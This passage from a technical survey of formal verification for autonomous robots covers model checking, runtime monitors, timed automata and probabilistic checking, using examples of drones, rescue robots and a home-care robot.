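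None of these tests can show that an assumption is true of the real robot. Ferrando and colleagues therefore generate a runtime monitor from the same description that restricts the model. When they accelerated in unsafe conditions in the simulator, the monitor reported the broken assumption. It took about half a millisecond to process each event. A report doesn't prevent a crash by itself, so they suggest using monitors during testing, or with a failsafe system after deployment.

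Monitors work less well for assumptions that contain "eventually". In the rover simulation, Ferrando and colleagues made the mast fail to open. The monitor reported this only when the agent gave its next command, to turn the wheels, because until then the mast might still have opened. No monitor can refute the assumption that continued landing eventually succeeds, because the drone might always land later, so the engineer would have to set a deadline. By contrast, if a low reading rose in flight, a monitor could immediately refute the assumption that a low reading stays low.

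### Finding a person on a three-by-three grid

Dennis and colleagues use assumptions about the environment to rule out runs during model checking and, afterwards, to connect what a robot believes with what is true. Their rescue robot searches nine squares, from (0,0) to (2,2), one at a time, and can detect a person only in the square it occupies.

In its part of the proof, the model checker shows that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been in every square. The model contains no person and no real position for the robot, so this result concerns only the robot's beliefs.

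To prove that the robot finds the person, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

- **Correct sensors:** the robot believes it sees a person if and only if it is in the same square as the person.
- **Correct movement:** the robot believes it is in a square if and only if it is in that square.
- **A stationary person:** there is a person in some square of the grid who stays there.

Suppose the person is in square (2,1) and the robot's sensors and movement are correct. If the robot ever believes it sees a person, its sensors are right, so it is in the person's square and has found them. If it never believes this, then by the model checker's result it eventually believes it is in (2,1). Because its movement is correct, it really is there with the person, and its sensors must then make it believe it sees them, which is a contradiction. So the robot finds the person. The Logics Workbench,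 the automatic prover that Dennis and colleagues used, confirmed the result for the nine squares.

The argument needs all three assumptions. If the person can move, they might step into (0,0), which the robot has already checked, just as the robot moves on to (0,1). The robot then searches the other squares and leaves without finding them. The argument also fails if the sensors miss someone under rubble, or if the wheels slip and the robot marks (2,1) as empty while it is still in (1,1).

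In the printed program, the assumption that the robot moves correctly is strictly true only if moves take no time. The robot adds the belief that it is in the next square just before it orders the move, so the belief is false until the robot arrives. An engineer could fix this by having the robot add the belief only when the motion software reports that it has arrived. Other methods are needed to check how well real sensors and motors meet such assumptions.

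### Searchers, lifters and satellites

The searcher has to cooperate with the robot that lifts rubble, but Dennis and colleagues check the two separately, with random sensor reports and messages standing in for everything outside each robot. The first check shows that if the searcher believes it has found a person, it eventually believes it has sent the lifter a message with a location:

□(B(s, found) → ◇ B(s, sent))

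The second shows that if the lifter believes it has received such a message, it eventually believes the person is free:

□(B(l, received) → ◇ B(l, free))

These results don't connect, because nothing says that a message that the searcher sends will reach the lifter. Dennis and colleagues add this as an assumption:

□(B(s, sent) → ◇ B(l, received))

Chained together, the three formulas imply that if the searcher believes it has found a person, the lifter eventually believes that the person is free. This method is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each robot guarantees something if its surroundings behave in a certain way, and a proof then combines the guarantees. This avoids searching every combination of the two robots' states. If each robot had 1,000 states, a joint model could have a million, while the separate checks would cover 2,000. After changing the lifter's program, an engineer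 also has to repeat just the lifter's check.

The conclusion is still about beliefs. In this version the lifter concludes that the person is free because it has moved some rubble. For the more careful lifter in the previous section, which waits for its sensors to report that the person is clear, Dennis and colleagues need another assumption, that whenever the lifter intends to free the person, it eventually believes the rubble is clear. The searcher's guarantee, as printed, also requires only a message about some square, so a searcher that sent the wrong square would satisfy it. The lifter would then dig in the wrong place, and the chain of formulas would still hold.

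An assumption about one robot can often become a property to check on another. In the satellite study, a leader tells four followers which positions to take in a formation. Dennis and colleagues proved that the leader eventually believes the formation is complete, assuming that each follower eventually reports that it is holding its position. They then checked the follower's program and found that a follower eventually sends this report if it can plan and carry out the move. The combined result still assumes that messages arrive and that the moves succeed. The team left thruster failures out of the formation checks to save time, so these results don't cover a formation in which a satellite breaks down.

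Combining guarantees is unsafe when they depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the searcher guarantees to send a location once the lifter says it is ready, and the lifter guarantees to say it is ready once it receives a location. Each program can pass its own check, and the robots can still wait for each other forever. This doesn't happen in the rescue example because the searcher sends its message without waiting for the lifter.

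## Choosing a model checker and limiting the number of states

The number of states in a model is the product of the number of values each variable can take. The toy drone's model has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The real pylon drone's model has 16 variables and 221,184 states, or 2¹³ × 3³, so 13 variables must have two values and the other three must have three. One more yes-or-no variable would double the total to 442,368. Researchers call this growth state explosion.

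The number of transitions can grow even faster. With unrestricted inputs, it is the square of the number of states. Dinh and Holvoet report 221,184 states for the pylon drone's policy, from which we can calculate about 4.9 × 10¹⁰ transitions, a figure they don't give. Whether a model checker can check a model this large depends largely on how it represents states and transitions.

### Explicit search

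An explicit-state model checker visits states one at a time. It stores each state in memory and follows every transition out of it, as in the worked example of the toy drone's take-off rule. This works well when the model can reach only a small share of the possible combinations of variable values.

Explicit-state model checking works badly when the inputs are unconstrained. The checker has no compact way to record that any state can follow any other, so it generates all 221,184 successors of each state separately. Nearly all of them are repeats, but the checker can detect a repeat only after generating it. At a million transitions per second, this would take nearly 14 hours.

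### Symbolic search

A symbolic model checker works with whole sets of states. It usually stores each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the variables. For example, the toy drone's policy orders a landing in states 4, 5 and 6, where the drone is flying and either has reached its destination or has a low battery. The first question in the diagram for this set is whether the drone is flying. If it isn't, the state is outside the set. If it is, the next question is whether it has reached its destination, and the battery matters only if it hasn't. The diagram leaves out questions that make no difference and merges identical parts, so a small diagram can represent billions of states.

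The checker takes the diagram for the initial states, computes the diagram for all their successors in one operation, combines the two, and repeats this until no new states appear. It uses similar operations to find loops through accepting states.

This method handles unconstrained inputs easily. "Any state can follow any other" is a formula that is always true, so its diagram has almost no nodes, however many transitions it represents. In *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning*, Qu and Veres (2018) use BDDs to check whether a robot's rules and beliefs contradict each other, and argue that the method is fast enough to run while the robot is working.

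A BDD can also become very large, depending on the order of the questions and how the engineer encodes the problem. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) compares encodings in software that uses BDDs to construct a robot's supervisor automatically. For a task that included opening a fridge and a pantry, one encoding needed 8.2 times as many diagram nodes as another and took 110 times as long, in a single trial of each.

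### Bounded search

A bounded model checker looks only for counterexamples up to a chosen length. It gives every variable a separate copy for each step, then writes one formula that is true exactly when the copies describe a run that starts in a permitted state, follows the model's transitions, and breaks the property. A SAT solver then searches for values that make the formula true. The formula can represent an infinite run by requiring the last state to equal an earlier one, so that the steps between them repeat forever.

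In the low-battery example from the previous section, the bound determines whether the checker finds a counterexample. The property was that a drone with a low battery eventually lands, assuming that a drone that keeps trying to land will succeed. If the bound is two states, the second must equal the first, so the drone stays in one state forever. A drone that is always flying with a low battery is always ordered to land, and the assumption rules out that run, so the checker finds no counterexample. If the bound is three states, the checker finds the run in which the drone alternates between states 4 and 3, so it would have been wrong to report the two-state result as a proof.

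A bounded check that finds no counterexample proves the property if the bound is high enough. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues explain in *Completeness and complexity of bounded model checking* that every finite model and LTL property have a "completeness threshold", a length such that if there is no counterexample up to it, there is none at all. They describe how to compute an upper estimate of the threshold, but the estimate may be too large to be useful. SAT solvers can also support proofs about runs of every length, for example through k-induction, one of the methods Biere and Kröning list in *SAT Based Model Checking*. For a safety property, k-induction shows that the first k states of every run satisfy it and that any k states in a row that satisfy it lead to another that does.

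### Five model checkers on one drone

Dinh and Holvoet compared five model checkers on the pylon drone's policy, which they had deployed on a DJI Matrice 100. ProB, SPIN and TLC used explicit search, NuSMV used BDDs, and Alloy used bounded search up to length 50. They also made a simplified version of the policy, with six variables, 64 states and six actions, to check that their models were correct. Each checker had 20 minutes per property on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory.

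The table shows how long each checker took to verify the properties with all the necessary assumptions. Only three of the four properties apply to the simplified policy, because it leaves out the variables for permission to fly.

| Checker | Simplified policy | Full policy |
|---|---|---|
| ProB | 1.6 to 31 seconds | none verified |
| SPIN | 0.5 seconds for notification; the other two not verified | none verified |
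| TLC | 1.1 to 1.4 seconds | none verified |
| Alloy | 0.4 to 0.6 seconds | 1.0 to 4.0 seconds, up to length 50 |
| NuSMV | about 0.01 seconds | 0.02 to 0.6 seconds |

Fifty steps of 100 milliseconds cover only about five seconds of flight, but many faults would show up in short runs because the model can jump from any state to any other in one step. NuSMV, whose search had no length limit, also verified the same four properties.

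Dinh and Holvoet attribute the failures of ProB, SPIN and TLC to state explosion, which is plausible for the full policy. But SPIN also failed on two properties of the simplified policy, and state explosion can't fully explain that. The simplified policy has 64 states and at most 4,096 transitions, and TLC, which also uses explicit search, took little more than a second to check it. SPIN probably failed because of the formulas. Dinh and Holvoet gave it each property and its assumptions as one long formula, and the automaton for a formula can grow exponentially with the formula's length. TLC doesn't accept formulas of this form, so they built the assumptions into the model instead. They also gave long formulas to ProB, which took 31 seconds on the completion property, and to NuSMV, which handled them without difficulty.

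Other modelling choices affected the comparison. In NuSMV, Dinh and Holvoet defined each of the 17 actions as an abbreviation for the condition that triggers it, so the actions didn't need their own yes-or-no variables. They give this as one reason for NuSMV's speed. ProB has two settings that limit how many starting states and how many successors it considers. Unless the user raises both to the total number of states, ProB may not search the whole model and can miss faults.

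Any comparison of this kind also tests how well the models were translated into each tool's input language. Van Beek had to write automatic translations to compare NuSMV with LTSmin, because neither tool could read the other's models. Dinh and Holvoet don't claim that their five models were the best possible, and they warn that conclusions from one drone "cannot blindly be generalized". The drone example also suited SPIN poorly, because SPIN was designed for several processes running side by side and the drone's policy is a single process.

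### The home-care robot

Dinh and Holvoet also cite two studies of the Care-O-bot, a home-care robot, and say that NuSMV could verify properties there that SPIN could not, but the studies don't support this.

In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014) modelled a robot that works in a suburban house, which the University of Hertfordshire has fitted with sensors. The robot has 31 behaviours, such as telling the resident that the fridge door is open. The researchers described these behaviours in Brahms, a language for modelling teams of people and machines, and translated the model automatically for SPIN. SPIN verified all four properties they tried, in 20 to 31 seconds each. The searches covered at least 652,573 states and used 10 to 12 GB of memory.

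In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues then translated the behaviours for NuSMV by hand. This model had 130,593 reachable states, and NuSMV took 6 to 12 seconds to check each of seven properties. Three held and four failed. Two of the failed properties correspond to ones that SPIN had verified, including the property that the robot eventually goes to the kitchen when the resident sends it there.

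The results differ because the models differ. In the SPIN model, the resident does one thing at a time and the doorbell never rings, so only one behaviour can start at a time. In the NuSMV model, the sensors can take any value at any time, and the model includes the priorities between behaviours and which of them the robot can interrupt. If the doorbell rings while the robot is on its way to the kitchen, the robot may stop and never get there. The SPIN result therefore depended on the assumption that the doorbell never rings, which may not hold in a real house.

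The running times don't show which tool is better either, because the researchers used different computers and different models. Dixon and colleagues think their model was smaller because they avoided constructs that Brahms needs and left out short delays.

A later study shows how a more detailed environment affects explicit search. In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (2015), Webster, Dixon and colleagues kept SPIN but gave the modelled resident more to do. They took the extra activities from sensor records of a person who lived in the house for about four and a half days. The largest model also allows activities to overlap, such as having a meal and taking medicine. These are the figures for the kitchen property:

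| Choices open to the resident | States | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 302,160 | 399 MB | 10 seconds |
| 26 | 1,122,836 | 1,223 MB | 107 seconds |
| 133 | 4,470,619 | 5,354 MB | 872 seconds |

All four properties held in every version. Webster and colleagues also tried to replay the whole record as one fixed sequence of events, but SPIN could handle only the first 21 hours because its input language allows at most 255 names of a certain kind, not because there were too many states.

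### Making the model smaller

**Logic minimisation** rewrites a policy table as shorter formulas. This makes the model's description much shorter but doesn't change the number of states. Dinh and Holvoet used the program Espresso, which reduces the toy drone's eight rows to one formula for each of its three actions. For example, the drone lands if it is flying and has either reached its destination or run low on battery. The formulas give the same actions as the table in every row, so this step hides no faults unless Espresso has a bug. An engineer can check for such a bug by comparing the formulas with the table on all 221,184 rows.

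**Slicing** removes whatever cannot affect the property. Dixon and colleagues used NuSMV's version, which keeps the variables in the formula and every variable they depend on, directly or indirectly, and ignores the rest. This is safe as long as it finds every dependency. Slicing program code needs more care with liveness properties. Suppose a robot's program waits forever for a broken camera before it moves. If the slicer deletes the waiting loop because the camera isn't part of the property, the model checker will wrongly conclude that the robot eventually moves.

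**Predicate abstraction** replaces a detailed value with true-or-false facts about it. For example, a battery gauge with 101 percentage values can become the single fact "below the threshold". The smaller model hides no faults if it allows every change that any of the original percentages would allow. Such a model is called an over-approximation. It also allows some impossible behaviour, such as a fully charged battery dropping below the threshold in a single step, so it can raise false alarms. A tool can then add another fact, such as "above 50 percent", and check again. An engineer who builds the smaller model by hand may leave out a change that can really happen, and the check can then miss a fault.

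Simplifying time is riskier. The Care-O-bot warns the resident only after the fridge door has been open for 30 seconds, but Dixon and colleagues left out delays of a minute or less. Their model lets the robot react at once, so it omits some real runs in which the robot starts doing something else while the door is open. A fault that occurs only during those 30 seconds would not show up. Gainer, in *Verification for a Robotic Assistant*, describes a program that automatically translates the robot's rules for NuSMV and lets the user choose how much timing to keep. The resulting model was about eight times smaller than the handwritten one with the default settings, which ignored the delays, and about twice as large with the delays included. Checking the seven properties gave the same results as in the handwritten model, so the missing delays did not affect those results.

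**Partial-order reduction** helps when several processes act independently. Suppose two drones inspect separate pylons, in ten steps each. They can interleave their steps in 184,756 orders, which pass through 121 combined states. If the steps are independent and their order doesn't affect the property being checked, the checker can explore one order and visit only 21 states without missing any faults. A property about the distance between the drones does depend on the order, so the checker would have to keep the other orders. The method also can't be used with formulas that count individual steps, such as those with "at the next step".

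**Hash compression**, which Webster and colleagues used in the later SPIN study, saves memory by storing a short code in place of each state. If two states have the same code, the checker treats the second as already visited and may miss a fault beyond it. With 64-bit codes and a few million states, the chance that any two states share a code is less than one in a million.

### Which checker to try first

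| Problem | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| One policy with many inputs that can change freely | Symbolic search, for example with NuSMV |
| Several programs or robots that exchange messages | Explicit search with partial-order reduction, for example with SPIN |
| An early design that probably contains errors | Bounded search, for example with Alloy |
| A model with many variables but few reachable states | Explicit search, for example with SPIN or TLC |

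Deadlines and probabilities need specialised checkers, and checking the agent's own program usually takes much longer than checking a separate model.

Only the first row of the table is based on a direct comparison, which covered one drone. The other rows are based on how the methods work. In an example from the survey by Luckcuck and colleagues that fits the second row, researchers used SPIN to check the communication software of a humanoid robot. But the survey doesn't show whether other tools would have worked better than the ones people chose.

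Trying two checkers on a small version of the problem is worthwhile before committing to one. If the checkers give different results for a property, the models written for them probably differ, and the engineer can look for the difference while the models are still small enough to read.

### Timeouts and bounded passes

If a check times out, the engineer can report only that this tool reached no answer on this model within the given time and memory. A long search without a counterexample can mislead engineers into thinking the property holds. For example, the pylon drone's full policy violates its properties when no assumptions are made. Alloy and NuSMV quickly found counterexamples, and SPIN found one for the landing property in 2 minutes 43 seconds, but ProB and TLC found none within their 20-minute limit.

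An explicit checker that stops early may also give the number of states it visited. The engineer can then say that the checker found no violation of a safety property in those states, but this is closer to a test result than to a proof.

When a bounded check passes, the engineer can report that the model has no counterexample up to the bound, under the listed assumptions. In the Alloy check of the pylon drone, the bound was 50 steps. To call the property "verified" without giving the bound, the engineer needs either an argument that the bound reaches the completeness threshold or a second, unbounded check, such as the one done with NuSMV. The engineer can report a counterexample without giving the bound, because a single run shows that the model violates the property.

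## Checking deadlines and probabilities

The formula □(obstacle → ◇ stopped) is too weak for a robot that works near people, because a robot that detects an obstacle and stops an hour later satisfies it. The requirement needs a deadline, such as 400 milliseconds. "Always" can also be too strong, since □¬(part dropped) is false of any robot whose gripper sometimes slips. An engineer can assume that the gripper never slips, but the result then doesn't show how often the robot will drop a part, so it would be more useful to calculate the probability of a drop.

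LTL can express some deadlines by counting steps. The toy drone decides every 100 milliseconds, so "within three steps" means within 300 milliseconds. This stops working when several programs run side by side at different rates, because a step no longer has a fixed length.

### Clocks, guards and invariants

A timed automaton is a finite set of states with clocks, which are variables that all increase at the same rate as time passes. Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced timed automata in the early 1990s. Transitions between states take no time and can reset a clock to zero. A guard is a condition on the clocks that must hold for a transition to occur. An invariant is a condition that must hold while the automaton stays in a state, so the automaton has to leave before the condition becomes false.

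Suppose a robot's laser detects an obstacle. The robot waits for its next control cycle, decides what to do, and brakes. Clock x measures the time in the current state and returns to zero at each transition. Clock y measures the time since the obstacle appeared. All times are in milliseconds.

| State | Invariant | Guard for leaving | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | x ≤ 50 | none | Deciding |
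| Deciding | x ≤ 20 | x ≥ 5 | Braking |
| Braking | x ≤ 300 | x ≥ 100 | Stopped |

The property is that the robot reaches "Stopped" by the time y is 400. A clock can take infinitely many values, so the checker works with ranges of values. When the robot starts deciding, y is between 0 and 50. When it starts braking, y is between 5 and 70, and when it stops, y is between 105 and 370. The property therefore holds. It would also hold with a deadline of 370, but not with one of 369.

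A guard permits a transition but doesn't force it, so if the engineer deletes the invariant on "Deciding", the automaton can stay there forever and the property fails. An invariant can hide a fault, however. If the real program sometimes takes 80 milliseconds to decide, the robot can take 430 milliseconds to stop, but the checker never explores those runs because the invariant rules them out.

Three maximum times are easy to add up by hand, but the worst case is harder to work out when programs share data. If the deciding program sometimes has to wait 40 milliseconds for a mapping program to release the map, the worst case rises to 410 milliseconds and the robot misses its deadline. Real robots have dozens of pieces of code that can delay each other like this, so engineers use tools such as UPPAAL, a checker for timed automata from Uppsala and Aalborg universities (Behrmann, David and Larsen,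 *A Tutorial on Uppaal*, 2005).

### Timing a navigation robot

Researchers at LAAS-CNRS in Toulouse check the timing of the software that runs below the agent and reads the laser, builds the map and drives the wheels. They write this software in GenoM, a framework in which developers must split each module into short pieces of C or C++ code. For each piece, the developer states which shared data it uses, which pieces can follow it, and the longest time it can take to run.

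*Model Checking Real-Time Properties on the Functional Layer of Autonomous Robots* (Foughali, Berthomieu and colleagues) translates these descriptions automatically into Fiacre, a formal language for systems with timing. A piece of code that takes at most 50 milliseconds becomes a transition that can happen at any time up to that limit. If the piece needs shared data, it also gets a waiting state, which it can leave only when no conflicting piece is running. A compiler turns the Fiacre model into a time Petri net, a relative of the timed automaton, and the TINA toolbox searches it.

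To check a deadline, the compiler adds an observer to the model. The observer starts timing when the first event happens and enters an error state if the second event is late. TINA then only has to check that no run reaches the error state.

Foughali and colleagues applied this to Mana, an outdoor robot with four navigation modules, nine threads and more than 35 pieces of code. Every task finished within its period when they checked each module separately. When they checked all four together, only the motion planner's task, which has a period of 500 milliseconds, still did. The other tasks, with periods of 50 milliseconds, could overrun because the modules had to wait for each other's data, which the separate checks had left out. Using TINA, they also showed that none of the late tasks waits forever, and that doubling the period of the task that sends speeds to the wheels would stop it from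 overrunning.

They also proved that the robot stops following speed commands at most 72 milliseconds after a request to the wheel module. TINA found a counterexample when the limit was 71 milliseconds. At two metres per second, the robot covers up to 14 centimetres in 72 milliseconds, and its braking distance adds to that distance.

The figure depends on which request the robot receives. A follow-up paper, *GenoM3 Templates* (Foughali, Ingrand and Mallet, 2018), proved a bound of 560 milliseconds, or about 1.1 metres at the same speed, for a stop request sent to the motion planner instead, which takes a longer route through the software. The robot in the second model also had a four-core processor, whereas in the first every task had its own core. The 560 milliseconds is the sum of two separate bounds, so the true worst case may be shorter.

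The same paper shows that a timing result can depend on the computer. Its example is a hovering drone with 13 tasks, some of which run a thousand times a second. All periodic tasks meet their deadlines if the processor has at least three cores, but with two cores, the task that estimates the drone's position can miss its deadline.

All these proofs rely on maximum execution times for the pieces of code, which the researchers measured by running the software. A measured maximum is only the longest time observed, so the robot may exceed the proved bound if, for example, a crowded map takes longer to process. The proofs also assume that the translation into Fiacre is correct. The designers of GenoM and Fiacre reviewed the translation, but nobody proved it correct. Dal Zilio, Hladik and colleagues (2023), in *A formal toolchain for offline and run-time verification of robotic systems*, reduce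 this second risk by running the formal model itself as a drone's flight controller.

*A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025) uses Fiacre and TINA for decisions too. A behaviour tree is a program that arranges conditions and actions in a tree and goes through them at every clock tick. For a drone that surveys an area, the model had 49 million states and took an hour and 16 minutes to build. Ingrand proved that the tree starts the landing action within two ticks of the battery becoming critical, if each node takes one tick. The proof gives no limit on when the drone reaches the ground.

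### Markov decision processes

To calculate probabilities, engineers usually model a robot as a Markov decision process (MDP). In each state, the robot can choose between several actions, and each action has a probability of leading to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, so the state has to include any history that affects them. Once a policy determines the robot's choices, the model becomes a Markov chain, in which all transitions are probabilistic.

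A typical query asks for the maximum probability of reaching the goal. In PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, it looks like this:

Pmax=? [ F goal ]

F is PRISM's symbol for "eventually". The checker returns the probability under the best policy and can also return the policy itself. If the environment determines some choices, such as whether a person steps in front of the robot, the maximum is too optimistic. To get a guarantee for a fixed robot program, the engineer asks for the minimum probability over everything the environment might do.

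Let V(s) be the maximum probability of reaching the goal from state s. It is 1 at the goal and 0 in any state from which the robot can't get there. Everywhere else,

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. One standard method, value iteration, starts with 0 for every state except the goal and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

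### A door that is usually open

Suppose a delivery robot has to reach a room. Its battery allows either three tries at the nearest door or one detour, but not both. The detour succeeds with probability 0.95. The door is open with probability 0.7 on each try, independently of the other tries.

With one try left, the robot gets through with probability 0.7. With two left, the probability is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, because the robot either gets through on the first try or fails and tries again. With three, it is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.973. The maximum probability of reaching the room is therefore 0.973, and the best policy is to use the door.

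This calculation is correct, but the model may not be:

| How the door really behaves | Probability of getting through in three tries | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Open with probability 0.7 on each try, independently | 0.973 | Door |
| Open with probability 0.5 on each try, independently | 0.875 | Detour |
| Open all day with probability 0.7, otherwise shut all day | 0.7 | Detour |

In the second row, the engineer's probability is wrong. In the third, the probability is right but the tries aren't independent, so a robot that finds the door shut gains nothing by trying again. Given the first model, a checker will compute 0.973 and select the door in all three cases.

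More data may not reveal the third case. If the robot visits the door once a day and finds it open on 70 days out of 100, its records fit the first and third rows equally well. To tell them apart, someone has to try the door several times on the same day.

### Policies on real robots

*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), a survey of the field's applications, reports that robotics researchers increasingly use probabilistic model checkers to produce policies as well as to check finished designs. One of its examples is a long-term project with mobile robots in offices and care homes. The robots' own control software repeatedly solved MDPs to decide how to carry out tasks as the map of the building changed. The survey also mentions work that adds the errors of neural-network perception to the model.

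Another example is an underwater vehicle that collects data from sensors on the bed of a lake or sea. The vehicle's estimate of its position is poor, and the amount of data a sensor holds is unknown until the vehicle makes contact. Budd, Salavasidis and colleagues (2022) modelled this as an MDP in *Probabilistic Planning for AUV Data Harvesting from Smart Underwater Sensor Networks*. They ran a simulator many times to estimate the probability of reaching each place and the time needed. PRISM then computed a policy that maximises the expected value of the data collected in 75 minutes. The vehicle carried the policy as a lookup table of about one gigabyte.

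They tested it with five sensors in Loch Ness, Scotland. For comparison, they wrote a simple plan of the kind common in industry, which visits the sensors by the shortest route and aims to spend equal time at each. Both started with the same data in the sensors. Data about rare events counted five times as much per byte as ordinary measurements.

| Test | MDP policy | Hand-designed plan |
|---|---|---|
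| Loch Ness, one run each | 8,860 | 5,256 |
| Simulation, average of 20 runs each | 7,939 | 5,527 |

In the lake, the policy skipped the most distant sensor and spent the time at sensors closer to its destination. Kwiatkowska and colleagues correctly say that the policies outperformed hand-designed ones in a real-world trial, but the trial consisted of one run of each. The simulations give better statistical support, although Budd and colleagues tuned the simulator to resemble the trial and gave the sensors the same data in every run. The hand-designed plan also had a fixed timetable, while the policy could react to what each sensor reported, so a hand-written rule that reacted to the reports might have come closer to the policy's performance.

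A high expected value doesn't rule out bad missions. An operator who cares more about getting the vehicle back would need a different query, such as the maximum probability of returning on time.

### Sampling runs

Exact probabilistic checking is also subject to state explosion. Budd and colleagues note that their state space grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Statistical model checking avoids building the state space. It simulates many random runs of the model, checks the property on each, and estimates the probability as the proportion of runs that satisfy it.

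The user chooses a maximum error ε and an allowed chance δ that the estimate is off by more than that. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sufficient number of runs:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), this method needs 18,445 runs, however many states the model has. Other statistical methods can need fewer. *Towards Verifying Robotic Systems Using Statistical Model Checking in STORM* (Lampacrescia, Klauck and Palmas, 2025) presents SMC Storm, a tool that lets the user choose between several such methods.

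*AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) used SMC Storm with this error and confidence to check an assembly robot that sometimes drops a block. It estimated the probability that the robot would either finish moving the block or, if the move was aborted, start its recovery routine by a deadline. The estimate was 0.499. The sampled runs showed that this was because the robot's behaviour tree checked for a fallen block only before starting the move, and in the model the block fell during half of the moves. Henkel and colleagues changed the tree to keep checking during the move, and the estimate rose to 1.

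An estimated probability of 1 is weaker than a proof. If all 18,445 runs succeed, the engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the model fails in fewer than about one run in 6,000. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs has an 83 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of this size. Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can miss rare cases, but also write that the second result confirms that the robot works as expected.

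The 95 percent means that if the engineer repeated the sampling procedure many times, at least 95 percent of the estimates would be within 0.01 of the model's true probability. It doesn't account for errors in the model. If real blocks fall in a way that the robot's sensors can't detect, and the model omits this, taking more samples won't correct the estimate.

When sampling, a tool also has to resolve every choice in the model. If it picks the door or the detour with equal probability, it will estimate about 0.96, the average of 0.973 and 0.95, rather than the maximum or the minimum. Kwiatkowska and colleagues say that sampling works particularly well on Markov chains, which have no such choices, and on properties that cover a limited time.

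The gain in speed can be large. Henkel and colleagues compared their method with BehaVerify, a tool that searches behaviour-tree models exhaustively, on a robot moving around a grid. BehaVerify was faster on grids up to 110 squares wide, but its running time grew exponentially with the width, while their method's grew linearly. The results aren't equivalent, though, because only BehaVerify covers every run.

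The GenoM researchers turned to sampling when exact checking became too slow. In *Statistical Model Checking of Complex Robotic Systems*, Foughali, Ingrand and Seceleanu (2019) used the statistical version of UPPAAL on a drone's navigation software because the ordinary version couldn't handle it. The method in *A Two-Step Hybrid Approach for Verifying Real-Time Robotic Systems* (Foughali, 2020) first tests a condition that guarantees that the most critical tasks meet their deadlines, then uses sampling for other properties. This division seems sensible for a robot whose flight controller must never be late, because a small sampled failure rate would still allow some late runs.

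### When nobody knows the probabilities

An engineer who is unsure of a probability can give the checker a range. Suppose the robot has tried the door 20 times and found it open 14 times. The best estimate is still 0.7, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.88. With three independent tries, the probability of getting through is between 0.84 and 0.998. A policy that maximises the worst case takes the detour, because 0.95 is better than 0.84. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call these models uncertain or robust Markov models. They suit probabilities estimated from limited data, but wide ranges can make the robot very cautious.

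Parametric model checking leaves the probability as an unknown, p, and returns a formula. For the door, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)³, which exceeds 0.95 when p is above about 0.63. The engineer then only needs to know whether p is above 0.63. With 14 successes in 20 tries, this is still unclear, so collecting more data would be worthwhile before choosing the door.

The formulas can become too large to compute for realistic models. *Parametric Statistical Model Checking of UAV Flight Plan* describes a drone model whose parameters include the chance of a sensor failure and the strength and direction of the wind. Exact tools couldn't handle the model, so the paper introduces a method that uses sampled runs to estimate the failure probability as a function of the parameters.

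Calculations that use a range or a parameter for p still treat the tries as independent, so neither would account for a door that stays shut all day. The engineer has to add a variable to the model to record whether the door is open that day. The model sets this variable at random once, before the first try, and the checker then returns a probability of 0.7 for the door and selects the detour.

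## Checking the agent program instead of a separate model

A separately written model can differ from the robot's software. A programmer may change a rule in the software and forget to change the model, or the modeller may have misread the rule. Program model checking avoids this problem by exploring the runs of the program itself. AJPF does this for BDI agents, and its property language has operators for beliefs, goals and intentions.

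### A short Gwendolen program

A BDI agent stores its goals and its beliefs, which are the facts it works from and which may be wrong. Programmers write its plans in advance. In Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification, every plan has the form

trigger : guard ← body

The trigger is an event, usually a new belief or goal. The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals that must hold for the plan to apply. The body lists what the agent then does.

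Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, give a complete agent for an unmanned aircraft that has only three plans. Slightly simplified, they are:

```
+!fly       : {true}        ← +airborne
+airborne   : {true}        ← normal, +normalFlight, +direction(straight)
+collision  : {B airborne}  ← evade
```

The sign "+!" adds a goal and "+" adds a belief. The agent starts with the goal "fly", which triggers the first plan. That plan adds the belief "airborne", which triggers the second. The second plan sends the command "normal" to the aircraft's control system and records that the aircraft is flying normally and straight ahead. If the radar later reports a possible collision, the agent gains the belief "collision", which triggers the third plan. That plan's guard requires the belief "airborne", which the agent already has, so the agent sends the command "evade".

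Even a program this small is worth checking. The agent adds the belief "airborne" without consulting a sensor. If a collision report arrives before the agent adds this belief, the third plan's guard fails.

### Decisions in plans and in control code

Programmers can also write a robot's decisions into its control code, among the equations that govern speed and position. The traditional formal model for such a mixture is the hybrid automaton, in which each state has its own equations of motion. Dennis and colleagues give several reasons why complex decisions are hard to check in this form. The speeds and positions possible in one state depend on earlier states, so an engineer usually can't check the decision-making states alone. The most widely used kind of hybrid automaton allows only simple conditions, so one logical decision may become a chain of states. The automaton also describes the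 physical world, so it is a model rather than the code that runs.

A Gwendolen agent avoids these difficulties because it receives yes-or-no facts and sends commands, and its plans contain all its decisions. The checker can also read the agent's beliefs and goals directly from where they are stored. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends a BDI agent as a robot's executive partly for this reason. AJPF checks the code that the agent will run, and because it does this before deployment, it doesn't slow the robot down.

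The drawback is that somebody has to write the decisions in an unusual language. Benjumea and colleagues, who used Gwendolen for the nuclear inspection robot, acknowledge that few people use it and that its developers helped them.

### How AJPF explores the runs

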